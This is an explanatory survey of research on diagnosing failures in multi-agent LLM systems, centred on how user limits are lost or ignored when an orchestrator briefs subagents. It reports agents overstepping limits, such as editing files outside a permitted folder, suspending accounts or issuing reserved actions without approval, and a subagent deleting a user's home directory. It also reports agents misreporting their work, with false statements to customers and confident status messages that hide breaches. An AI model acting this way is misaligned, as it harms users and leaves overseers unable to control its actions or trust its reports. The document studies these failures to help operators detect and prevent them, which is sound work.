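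The tool automates much of the procedure described earlier. It converts the logs to a common format and writes constraints based on the specifications of the agent's tools, the policy (if there is one) and the run so far. Each constraint has a guard, which determines whether the constraint applies at a given step, and an assertion, which is either satisfied or violated. Some assertions are short programs, such as one that counts the available T-shirts in a tool's output and compares the total with what the agent told the customer. A language model checks the others by reading the text. The tool records each violation with its evidence, and a judge model uses that record to choose the critical step and its category.

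With GPT-5 as the judge, this evidence improved the diagnoses, but they were still often wrong. The figures below are for the best AgentRx configuration on each measure, which somewhat overstates the tool's performance because the best configuration differed between measures.

| Runs | Category, judge alone | Category, AgentRx | Exact step, judge alone | Exact step, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
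| τ-bench | 30.8% | 47.0% | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash | 58.7% | 65.9% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 35.6% | 46.2% | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed set | 46.7% | 59.3% | 51.9% | 61.5% |

On τ-bench, adding the violation record made the judge slightly worse at identifying adherence failures. It correctly labelled 75% of them with the checklist alone and 66.7% with the record as well. Barke and colleagues explain that the judge had been using adherence as a catch-all category, which helps it find the true cases but also leads it to label other kinds of failure as adherence failures.

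In AgentRx's analysis of 1,022 traces from MAST, adherence was the most common category overall, while disobeying the task specification ranked fourth in MAST's own labels. Part of the difference comes from choosing one critical failure per run, and part may come from the judge's tendency to default to adherence. Nobody had labelled the critical failures in those traces by hand, so there is no way to check which ranking is more accurate.

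### Whether a successful result rules out disobedience

AgentRx examines only failed runs, so it misses any disobedience in successful ones. This would matter little if disobedient agents usually failed, and an operator could then concentrate on failures. Cemri and colleagues provide a small test of this with ChatDev and MetaGPT. Their judge labelled the runs without information about which had succeeded. In ChatDev, disobedience (mode 1.1) appeared in 20% of successful runs and 25% of failed ones. In MetaGPT, it appeared in 33.3% of successful runs and 16.7% of failed ones.

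The percentages fit 2 of 10 successful runs and 5 of 20 failed runs for ChatDev, and 4 of 12 and 3 of 18 for MetaGPT. These counts are inferred, but they add up to the 30 runs per system whose results people had checked. They are too small to show that disobedience helps. If the label had no connection with success, a gap at least as wide as MetaGPT's, in the same direction, would still appear about a quarter of the time. Across both systems, 6 of 22 successful runs (27%) and 8 of 38 failed runs (21%) had the label, so a run's success is almost no guide to whether the system obeyed the specification.

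The same caution applies to Cemri and colleagues' claim that mode 1.5, which concerns stopping, is a critical bug because it appears almost exclusively in failed runs. By the same inference, the claim rests on four labels among 60 runs. If those labels were scattered at random, all four would land in failed runs about 15% of the time.

Larger studies of single agents also find violations in runs counted as successful. Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks. They checked each successful run against six requirements, including following the policy, reporting data accurately and respecting the customer's stated wishes. Depending on the model and task type, 27% to 78% of the successful runs broke at least one requirement. The researchers read all 131 such cases from the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them.

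Many of those violations were false statements, such as telling a customer about a rule that doesn't exist, and only a minority were forbidden actions. In the airline cases, actions that broke the policy made up 24% to 35% of the violations, depending on the model. So the share of successes that involved a forbidden action must be well below the headline range for some models, though it isn't negligible.

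In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) looked for unneeded changes in 6,728 patches that had passed their tests. The patches were written by 18 models for SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python coding tasks. They reversed one block of changes at a time, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On average, 11% of the code blocks in a patch were unneeded. Of the unneeded blocks they examined further, 89% changed how the program behaved.

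By the same method, about 14% of the code blocks in human developers' patches were unneeded, slightly more than in the agents' patches. Under a stricter check, the agents did worse than the humans by 4.5 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, how many tasks a model solved had almost no correlation with how much unneeded code it left. On a set of longer tasks, the more successful models tended to leave more.

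Whether an edit was needed is a separate question from whether it was allowed. A subagent could rewrite half the billing folder unnecessarily and still respect the user's limit, while a one-line repair to the date library could violate that limit even if the test can't pass without it. The method of Goel and colleagues is good at finding edits worth checking, but someone still has to compare them with the list of constraints.

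### Whether the model or the design is to blame

Once an operator establishes that a specification was disobeyed, they need to know what to change. Cemri and colleagues propose three causes of disobedience: poorly designed roles and workflow, a poorly specified request, and limitations of the underlying model.

In the Wordle case, stating the rule explicitly didn't help, which suggests that the request wasn't the main cause of the failure. Cemri and colleagues take this as a sign of poor system design, but both attempts used the same model, so its limitations could explain the result equally well. Having the model write the game alone from the same explicit request would help separate the two explanations.

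Their better evidence that design matters comes from an experiment in which they rewrote ChatDev's role prompts but kept the model and the user's request fixed. Success on 32 programming tasks rose from 25% to 34.4%, or three more tasks. The new prompts gave the chief executive agent the final say, but they also told the tester to look for edge cases, so the gain can't be credited to stricter roles alone.

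Cemri and colleagues ran two openly available models, Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion parameters) and CodeLlama (7 billion), in both ChatDev and MetaGPT, with 100 runs for each combination. The table gives the number of runs in which the judge found each mode, allowing a more direct comparison.

| Mode | Qwen, ChatDev | Qwen, MetaGPT | CodeLlama, ChatDev | CodeLlama, MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | 35 | 12 | 76 | 94 |
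| 1.2 Disobey role specification | 4 | 1 | 45 | 12 |
| 1.3 Step repetition | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| 2.3 Task derailment | 9 | 0 | 76 | 57 |

The choice of model affected mode 1.1, disobeying the task specification, more than the choice of framework did. Replacing Qwen with CodeLlama increased the number of runs with this label by 41 in ChatDev and 82 in MetaGPT. MetaGPT had fewer such runs than ChatDev with Qwen but more with CodeLlama.

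Stopping problems follow a different pattern. With Qwen, ChatDev had 94 runs with mode 1.5 and MetaGPT had 3, so an operator who saw only the ChatDev runs might have blamed the model for a problem that nearly disappears in another framework. The model still matters, since GPT-4o had the same label in only about 2 of 30 ChatDev runs, though on a smaller set of tasks. One possible explanation is that ChatDev relies on agents to write the marker that ends a conversation, and Qwen often doesn't. In that case, the operator could fix the problem by changing either the model or the stopping rule.

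The comparisons between stronger models count failures by whole category, so they are weaker evidence of disobedience itself. Within MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer system design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and inter-agent misalignment, but 1.56 times as many in verification. In the smaller set of 60 runs with GPT-4o, mode 1.1 appeared in 7 of each framework's 30 runs, which suggests that much of MetaGPT's advantage in system design came from other modes in that category.

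The framework seems to matter more in these comparisons between stronger models, whereas the model mattered more for disobedience in the Qwen and CodeLlama runs. These results are compatible because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are much closer in ability than a 32-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one, so swapping one for the other should change less. The size of either effect depends on which models and frameworks the researchers compared, so the results don't establish what percentage of failures is due to each in general. For a particular system, it is more informative to rerun the task that produced the breach several times with a different model and the same prompts, and then with the same model and a different workflow.

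## Finding the agent and the step that broke a limit

To repair a system that broke a limit, an operator needs to know which agent caused the breach and at which step. Researchers call finding this out "failure attribution". An orchestrator that left the limit out of its brief needs a different fix from a subagent that ignored its instructions, even if both runs end with the same forbidden edit.

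Most of them use a definition that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025 with the Who&When dataset. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a successful one, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later steps free to play out differently. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts:

decisive step = the smallest t such that step t is an error and correcting it makes the run succeed

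The step has to be an error, because otherwise almost any early choice could qualify, including the choice to delegate at all. AgentRx uses a similar concept, the "critical" failure, which is the earliest failure from which the run never recovered.

The last visible error is often not the decisive one. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail without raising an error message, and that the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, which caused the mistake in the final answer, where it is easiest to see.

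Applying the definition to a limit also requires deciding what counts as success, since the invoice test passes despite the forbidden edit. Suppose a run succeeds only if no file outside the billing folder changes, and the system either gets the test to pass or tells the user that it can't do so within the limit.

### The same forbidden edit with two different causes

In both of the runs below, a subagent edits the shared date library, which is outside the billing folder.

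| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. User's request | Includes "change files only in the billing folder" | The same |
| 2. Orchestrator's brief | "Find out why the invoice test fails and fix it" | The same, plus "change files only in the billing folder" |
| 3. Subagent's reading | Billing code and date library | The same |
| 4. Subagent's edit | Date library | The same |
| 5. Subagent's report | "Date error fixed, test passes" | The same |
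| 6. Orchestrator's answer | Tells the user the job is done | The same |
| **Decisive step** | **2, by the orchestrator** | **4, by the subagent** |

The two runs differ only in the brief. In both, the last visible error is at step 6, where the orchestrator accepts the report without looking at the changed files. Checking them and undoing the edit would have prevented the failure in either run, but each has an earlier error. In the second run the brief is correct, so the first error to correct is the edit itself.

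An investigator should also check whether the rule reached the subagent by another route, such as the project's instruction file. If it did, the subagent in the first run disobeyed it after all.

Even without another route, the diagnosis of the first run is only a hypothesis, because the subagent might have edited the library even if the brief had included the missing sentence. To test this, the investigator can restore the files to their state before step 2, add the sentence to the brief and rerun the remaining steps. Agents vary from run to run, so the test needs several runs with the added sentence and an equal number with the original brief. If the subagent breaks the limit in nine of ten runs without the sentence and one of ten with it, the omission was the main cause. If it breaks the limit in nine of ten either way, better briefs won't solve the problem.

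Few attribution methods run this test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a claim about what caused a failure should rest on a rerun or on an estimator checked against reruns. A judge that only reads a finished transcript can't separate a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. Some newer tools rerun the system from an intermediate point, but many still have a model predict how the corrected run would have gone.

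Breaches of a limit on a total are harder to trace because there may be no single forbidden action. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning system with a $3,000 budget. One agent collected lodging and transport options, and another combined $2,880 of lodging with $720 of transport, which put the trip $600 over budget. Each item was valid by itself. The total first exceeded the budget in the second agent's step, but the first agent had found no lodging that was both suitable for the family and cheap enough. If a better search would have found some, the search was the decisive step.

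### How well models find the decisive step

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. One part of the dataset contains logs from automatically assembled teams, which average about nine steps, and the other contains logs from Magentic-One, which average about 29.

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of using a model to find the agent and step responsible for an error. The model either read the whole log at once, read it step by step and decided each time whether the error had occurred, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the correct agent and 14.2% for naming the correct step. Naming the agent is easier because there are fewer candidates. In a run with three agents and 29 steps, a random guess finds the agent one time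 in three and the step one time in 29.

Identifying the responsible agent is enough to distinguish the two invoice runs, but not always enough to choose a repair. The orchestrator made two mistakes in the first run, and fixing its brief requires a different change from making it check the changed files.

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on Who&When logs, using a plain prompt and no special training.

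| Model | Short logs, agent | Short logs, step | Long logs, agent | Long logs, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8's apparent lead over Opus 5 on long logs is a difference of one log. A score of 10 out of 28 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 20% to 55%. Still, every model picked the wrong step more often than the right one on long logs, where an operator most needs help.

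Another approach is to train a model specifically for this task. *AgenTracer*, presented at ICLR 2026, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on failures produced by replaying runs and planting faults. On Who&When, the model beat much larger models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18%.

Zheng and colleagues looked for unused knowledge in small open models by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to pick out the faulty step. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the best prompt found the step in 14.3% of the short logs and the probe in 47.6%. Strengthening the connection between the parts of the model that locate the error and the parts that write the answer raised the model's own score to 30.2%. They conclude that models contain information about the error that doesn't reach their answers. But the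 probe was trained on labelled examples, and the prompted model wasn't. The probe also reads each step as the model processes it, before any later text, so it may have learned what faulty steps in this dataset tend to look like and nothing about their consequences.

BLADE is the method closest to the problem in the invoice example. It estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then checks at the likeliest handoffs whether the receiving agent introduced, inherited or repaired an error. Its final judgement uses these findings but can still choose any step. On 1,228 failed runs, BLADE found the right step more often than the same model reading the whole log at once, by 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points depending on the dataset. The dependency estimates gave mixed results, but the handoff checks added 2.4 to 3.4 points in all four datasets where Guo and colleagues measured them separately.

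At a handoff, BLADE checks for errors such as misreading a source, adopting it without verification and applying information where it doesn't belong. An orchestrator's failure to pass on a limit doesn't fit any of these well. BLADE extracts the task's requirements from the user's request, so it has the information to catch such an omission, but the published scores don't show how often it would.

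Most of BLADE's test runs come from *Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When, which has 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's makers planted an error in a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know what caused each failure. But planting errors can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one subset, made with a text-game agent, the agent's reasoning disappears from the log after the faulty step. Picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error in that subset 99.7% of the time, without understanding the failure.

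Both benchmarks, like AgentRx's data, contain only runs that failed at their task. In runs that pass their tests, accuracy at finding the source of a broken limit could be higher or lower than these scores.

### Finding every error in a trace

Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, set a broader task, which was to find every error in a trace and classify it. Their dataset has 148 traces with 841 errors, or 5.7 per trace. Some come from a manager and a search agent answering research questions from a benchmark called GAIA. The others come from a single agent working on software bugs from SWE-Bench. The categories fall into three areas:

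| Area | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Invented facts or tool results, poor retrieval, misread information, the wrong problem or tool, bad formatting, instructions not followed |
| System execution | Faulty tool definitions or setup, errors from outside services, exhausted resources, timeouts |
| Planning and coordination | Lost context or instructions, needless repeated tool calls, drift from the goal, badly managed subtasks |

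Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 353 of the 841 errors, or 42%. The researchers had added rules to the SWE-Bench agent's prompt, such as a cap on output length, partly to provoke mistakes, so this share doesn't apply to ordinary use.

One of the errors clearly broke a limit. The prompt told the agent to print no more than 500 characters, but it printed an entire output. The annotators put this under "context handling failures", the category for lost context or instructions, so someone who searched only for instructions not followed would miss it. Automatic judges would probably miss it too, because nearly every model scored zero on that category. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 0.18 (F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1).

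The strictest measure requires a model to give the right category at the right place in the trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 18.3% on the GAIA traces and 5.0% on the SWE-Bench ones. On location alone, it scored 54.6% and 23.8%. Length was part of the difficulty, since the SWE-Bench traces averaged about 617,000 tokens by GPT-4.1's count and three of the eight models couldn't process them in full. All eight date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but an operator can still help a judge by giving it a shorter trace.

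TRAIL's annotators rated each error's impact as low, medium or high, but they didn't mark which error was decisive. The ratings help to decide what to fix first, though an error rated high may be the consequence of an earlier one.

### When experts blame different steps

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) objects that a failure often has several reasonable explanations. One analyst may expect a system to search the web first and blame its early coding, while another accepts the coding and blames a later step. A benchmark that accepts only one answer marks one of them wrong.

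To measure this, they had three experts independently read 289 logs for a new benchmark, MP-Bench. The experts marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, and explained why and what the agent should have done. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by one.

This is good evidence that one label per run hides real disagreement, but it probably overstates how often experts disagree about the cause. The experts could mark any number of steps, and nobody asked them for the earliest decisive one. An expert who marks both a mistake and its consequences may have the same explanation as one who marks only the mistake. Planted errors don't completely remove the ambiguity either, since *DeFA* (2026) notes that some *Who&When Pro* runs have more than one acceptable answer.

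In and colleagues then had models rank the steps, and scored each ranking by how well it matched the experts' level of agreement, with 1 as a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long logs and 0.79 on the short ones, against 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look bad by requiring a single answer. That explains part of the difference, but their measure also gives partial credit, and they used newer models than the original Who&When study. Zheng and colleagues found that the single-answer version is still hard for even newer models.

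Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on that argument, is to combine one answer each from three models of different families. This worked better than combining three answers from the same model. On the long logs, the best combination scored 0.50 and the best single model scored 0.44.

An explicit limit leaves less room for disagreement about what happened, because the operator can check whether the date library changed. Experts could still disagree about responsibility. In the first invoice run, someone might blame the subagent for editing a shared library without asking, even though its brief allowed the edit. Reruns can show which changes would prevent the edit. If several would, the operator has to choose between them on grounds such as cost and reliability, and no attribution method can settle that choice.

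### Using the topology as a clue

A system's topology may help an investigator decide where to look first. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared MAST labels across 851 traces and found that the mix of failures differed sharply between topologies. Layered systems, in which work moves forward from stage to stage, had more withheld information and ignored input than expected. Systems with a central coordinator had more verification failures. An investigator could therefore start with the handoffs in a layered system and the coordinator's checks in a centralised one.

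The differences in the main data could come from the frameworks' prompts or tasks as easily as from topology, because each of the three frameworks has only one topology (ChatDev is layered, Magentic-One is centralised, and MetaGPT uses a shared message pool). This classification is also debatable, since Cemri and colleagues describe ChatDev as a hierarchy and MetaGPT as an assembly line. Liu and colleagues report similar patterns in two further sets of traces, one of which used a single codebase for all the topologies.

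They also report that shared message pools are prone to "specification violations", but this isn't evidence that agents in a shared pool disobey limits more often. They cite codes 2.2, 2.3 and 2.6 for this pattern, not 1.1, which is MAST's code for disobeying the task specification.

Their diagnostic tool, MAScope, infers the topology from the messages and gives it to a judge, along with a description of that topology's typical failures and how often each occurred in 400 earlier traces. With the correct topology, a small judge's average F1 across the 14 modes rose from 0.173 to 0.350, close to a larger model's unaided score of 0.372. The larger model improved much less, to 0.399.

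Some of the small judge's gain may simply reflect which failures are common in each framework. Its score rose only from 0.304 to 0.321 on a set with planted faults and other frameworks. MAScope also labels the types of failure in a run without naming an agent or a step, so its labels could be a reason to read the brief but couldn't show that the orchestrator dropped the limit.

### What a log must contain

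An investigator can trace a broken limit only if the log has the evidence that separates one cause from another. For the invoice example, that means four kinds of record:

| Record | What it settles |
|---|---|
| The user's exact words, including later messages | Whether the user set the limit, and how far it extended |
| Every brief and report in full, with sender, receiver and time | Whether the orchestrator passed the limit on |
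| Every tool call with its inputs and result, and the agent that made it | Which agent made the edit, and when |
| The text in each agent's context at each step | Whether the agent had the rule when it acted |

What each agent could see is the easiest of these to overlook, and even the definition of a trace that Liu and colleagues use leaves it out. Some systems replace the older part of a long context with a summary, so a subagent can receive a limit in its brief and lose it before editing a file. The log should therefore include those summaries and any instruction files that the system loaded automatically.

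For a rerun, the investigator needs a readable log, a copy of the files from before the suspected step, the model version and settings, and anything else that affects what the tools return. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how easily a saved state can be incomplete. They saved a test environment at 24 points and restored it, using tools that failed at random 5% of the time. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but at 9 of the 24 points they behaved differently from the original run. With tools that failed 20% of the time, they differed from the original at 20 points. The saved state had left out the random number generator's position in its sequence, and the differences disappeared once the researchers restored that too.

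Their test shows that comparing restored copies with one another is not enough. It doesn't show how often such gaps would lead to a wrong diagnosis, because it used a fixed program in place of a language model and the final scores never changed. Before changing the brief, an investigator should also rerun the original version and check that it behaves like the logged run. Hosted models may never reproduce a run exactly, in which case the investigator has to compare how often the breach occurs over many reruns with each brief.

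## Checking what is lost when one agent briefs another

An investigator who traces a forbidden edit back to the brief still has to find out why the brief didn't forbid it. The orchestrator may have lost the limit before writing the brief, known the limit but left it out, or included it in wording too weak to forbid the edit.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users' restrictions survive delegation, and classified each constraint at each handoff as preserved, weakened or absent. The same categories work for checking a brief by hand. Suppose the user wrote "change files only in the billing folder". A brief that repeats the sentence preserves the limit, and one that says "find out why the invoice test fails and fix it" omits it. "Focus on the billing folder" weakens it, because a subagent can focus there and still edit files elsewhere. A weakened limit is easy to miss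 because searching the brief for "billing folder" still finds a match.

### How a limit disappears

One cause is compaction, in which a system replaces older context with a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes a recurring pattern in which the summary keeps the objective but drops the prohibition, and the agent then does what was prohibited. An orchestrator that has lost a prohibition this way cannot pass it on in its briefs.

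A lost limit doesn't always lead to a breach. In one of the study's content-moderation tasks, two models worked with degraded constraints. One saved a recommendation to suspend five linked accounts and asked the policy lead to approve it, while DeepSeek V4 Flash suspended all five. When agents overstepped, their status messages stayed confident and on-task, so an operator reading only those messages would have had no warning.

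Even if the orchestrator still has the limit, the subagent usually sees only the brief. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which asks models to build AI agents, measured how often needed details are lost this way. Its orchestrator hands the coding to a subagent that sees only the text of each call and the files in the workspace. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator knew a detail that the code needed, such as the name of a data field, and never passed it on. The researchers counted these losses separately from details that the orchestrator never obtained and from mistakes by a subagent that had the detail. The true rate is probably higher, because they attributed the failure to the subagent if the detail arrived after it had written the code.

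Most of these losses occurred in a compliance-review task, where the affected builds averaged 0.18 and the others 0.44. A missing field name tends to produce a visible fault, but a missing prohibition may not.

An incomplete brief does less damage if the subagent asks about what is missing, but agents often make an assumption instead. The phone agent described earlier did this when it tried an email address as its username. In another AppWorld trace, the Spotify agent received a password in place of a token, the temporary credential that an app issues after a login. One question could have exposed either mistake. The same problem arises with a limit on scope when a subagent finds the fault outside its permitted folder and has to guess whether the user would allow an exception.

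Information can also be lost when a subagent reports back. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of web research, describes an executor that couldn't open a World Bank page because the site bars robots. The executor didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. The study also found that orchestrators trusted the executor's research less, even though their instructions described the executor as a specialist in factual questions. In the invoice example, an orchestrator might ignore a subagent's report that the fix is out of bounds and give the job to another subagent with a looser brief.

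These causes can look identical from outside. Cemri and colleagues point out that when information is missing, an agent may have withheld it, ignored it or lost it from its context. The only way to tell which happened is to check what each agent's context contained.

### Why agents leave out what others need

Cemri and colleagues attribute many of these failures to a collapse of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone else knows and needs to know. They doubt that message standards alone will help. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent provide a common message format for tools and agents from different developers, but the failures in MAST occurred between agents that already shared a framework and communicated in ordinary language. Even if a standard added a field for constraints, the orchestrator would still have to recognise which of the user's words belonged in it. *Signed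 but Not Safe* (2026) cites a study in which stating constraints explicitly reduced privacy leaks, but a typed data format didn't reliably do better than free text.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) fits this explanation. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts shared by all four agents pointed to the wrong option, and each of the deciding facts was known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running the other models did so in 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance because the shared facts were misleading.

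The experiment doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from agents keeping facts to themselves and how much from the others not believing them. It also had no orchestrator. An orchestrator starts with the user's whole request and only has to judge what each subagent needs, which should be easier than realizing that one's own information is decisive. Still, the gap between Mythos 5 and the rest suggests that this skill improves as models do. Cemri and colleagues recommend targeted training alongside better system design, and Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that systems relying on elaborate prompts wouldn't last.

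### Cognition's argument for sharing everything

If agents can't judge what others need, one solution is to share full traces with subagents. Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, proposed this in a June 2025 post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, this is its first principle, and the reason is that a subagent that gets only a message about its subtask doesn't know what decisions came before it and may misread the task.

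Yan's other principle is that actions carry decisions that nobody writes down. Suppose one subagent rewrites the invoice code to store amounts in whole cents, while another, working on tax, stores them as decimals. Each choice is reasonable, but neither appears in a brief, and the two pieces of code don't work together. *Why Cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025) concludes that subagents should see everything the main agent saw and did, and that the final agent should see everything from all the agents before it. Even that isn't enough when subagents work at the same time, because none of them can see what the others are deciding.

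This approach is attractive for limits on scope because every agent receives the user's own words, so the limits don't depend on anyone's paraphrase.

The best argument against sharing full traces is that separate contexts are the reason to delegate. If an orchestrator with 100,000 tokens of context gives a full copy to each of 20 subagents, the system has to process two million tokens before any of them starts work, and every subagent begins with the clutter that delegation was meant to keep out of its context. This is a strong objection to sharing full traces, but a much weaker one to passing on the user's limits, which might take up 50 words. Yan's argument about unstated decisions requires the whole trace because nobody knows in advance which decision will matter, but the user has already stated the limits, so the orchestrator can pass them on without the rest of the trace.

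LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* narrows the disagreement by observing that systems that mainly read are easier to build than those that write. Subagents that misunderstand each other may duplicate work when searching the web, but they can break code when they edit it together. Vague briefs still caused trouble in Anthropic's Research feature, which mainly reads.

Cognition has since moved towards delegation. In March, its *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) announced that a coordinating Devin could split a large task among others, each on its own virtual machine. It gives the same reason Cognition's critics gave, that a single session accumulates context until the quality of the work suffers, so each managed Devin gets "a clean slate". The coordinator can read the full trajectories of the Devins it manages. Full sharing therefore remains only from subagent to coordinator,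 which helps with finding a breach but doesn't show the user's limit to the agent doing the work.

The next month, in a post looking back on its original argument, Cognition wrote that "a narrower class works", in which several agents contribute intelligence "while writes stay single-threaded". This may mean that each piece of work has one writer. It can't mean that only one agent in the whole system writes, because Cognition suggested in its March announcement having managed Devins refactor a codebase in parallel batches.

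According to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of Cognition's April post, Cognition has a second agent review Devin's code without access to the conversation that produced it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, and about 58% of them are severe. Cognition credits the clean context, but the summary gives no figures for a reviewer that had seen the conversation, so the second review itself may matter as much as the clean context. Because the reviewer doesn't have the user's instructions, the coding agent has to filter its findings. Without that filter, the system can loop, disobey the user or do work outside the scope. Cognition still counts communication among its open problems, including how a subagent should report a discovery that ought to change what other subagents are doing.

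### When agents can read each other's messages

Agents don't necessarily use the messages they receive from each other. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and reply over several rounds. They catalogued 3,211 debates that ended with the wrong answer, on subjects including medicine, finance and coding, and compared them with 500 that ended with the right one.

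Recovery failures, in which agents don't correct an error or don't hold on to a correction, appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, but a debate that ends in the wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. Comparing failed debates with successful ones is more informative. An automatic annotator that wasn't shown the outcome found at least one error in 91.2% of the successes. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Persistent wrong framing, in which agents hold on to a mistaken view of the problem, appeared in 60% of failures and 8% of successes. Premature consensus appeared in 71% of failures and 20% of successes. These differences are also partly circular, since a group that drops its wrong framing is more likely to end up right.

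These debates between peers bear on delegation only indirectly, since no agent writes a brief or has to obey a limit. The models were open ones with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. The study comes closest to delegation when it compares debates with and without a hierarchy. Hierarchy made groups less likely to swing back and forth between answers but didn't reduce failures overall. Letting agents look up evidence helped far more, cutting the failure rate on two sets of research questions from 74.6% to 36.4%.

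### Tests of whether constraints survive handoffs

Papers directly testing whether limits hold when work is delegated appeared in 2026. Xu and colleagues open theirs with a real incident from July. A user asked Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced this to an agent that had full access to the filesystem, which the request had never authorised. The deletion alone doesn't show whether the delegating agent left the limit out of its brief or the subagent ignored it.

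The benchmark has 600 office tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and law. In each task, the user asks for some preparation and reserves certain actions for later approval. In one task, the agents should check and prepare a set of vendor payments but issue none until the user approves, although the tool that issues payments is available. Nobody attacks the system or plants misleading text, so any breach comes from the agents' own efforts to finish the job.

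Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks and a network of peers in 0.7%. The rate was 11.7% in hierarchies, where supervisors divided the work and passed it down, and it rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. The hierarchies also completed more of the required work, 97.1% of tasks compared with about 86% for the other arrangements. Team size doesn't explain the difference, because a network of eight peers had as many working agents as the deepest hierarchy and almost never took a reserved action.

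Xu and colleagues conclude that the user's authority gets lost as supervisors restate the task. They also had a judge model check whether the constraint had been weakened or dropped by the time it reached the agent doing the work. The results of that check complicate their explanation. The last two columns below are for three-level hierarchies.

| Models | Reserved action, single agent | Reserved action, hierarchy | Constraint weakened or lost, hierarchy |
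|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.7% | 26.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.2% | 33.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.3% | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.0% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| Sol leading Nano workers | – | 39.5% | 67.5% |

With Qwen, agents took a reserved action in a third of the tasks, but the judge found a damaged constraint in only 1.3%, so in most of those tasks the agent acted against a limit that had reached it intact. Across all the hierarchies of the first four models, the published figures imply that at least three-quarters of the tasks with a breach had no recorded loss. The judge missed about one loss in six when checked against human labels. That is far too few to explain the difference between breaches and recorded losses, unless the judge performed much worse on these models than in the check.

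So lost constraints can't be the main reason hierarchies of these four models overstep. Perhaps a worker gives more weight to its supervisor's instruction to finish a subtask than to the restriction that came with it. Deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and more tool calls, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these from the effect of depth.

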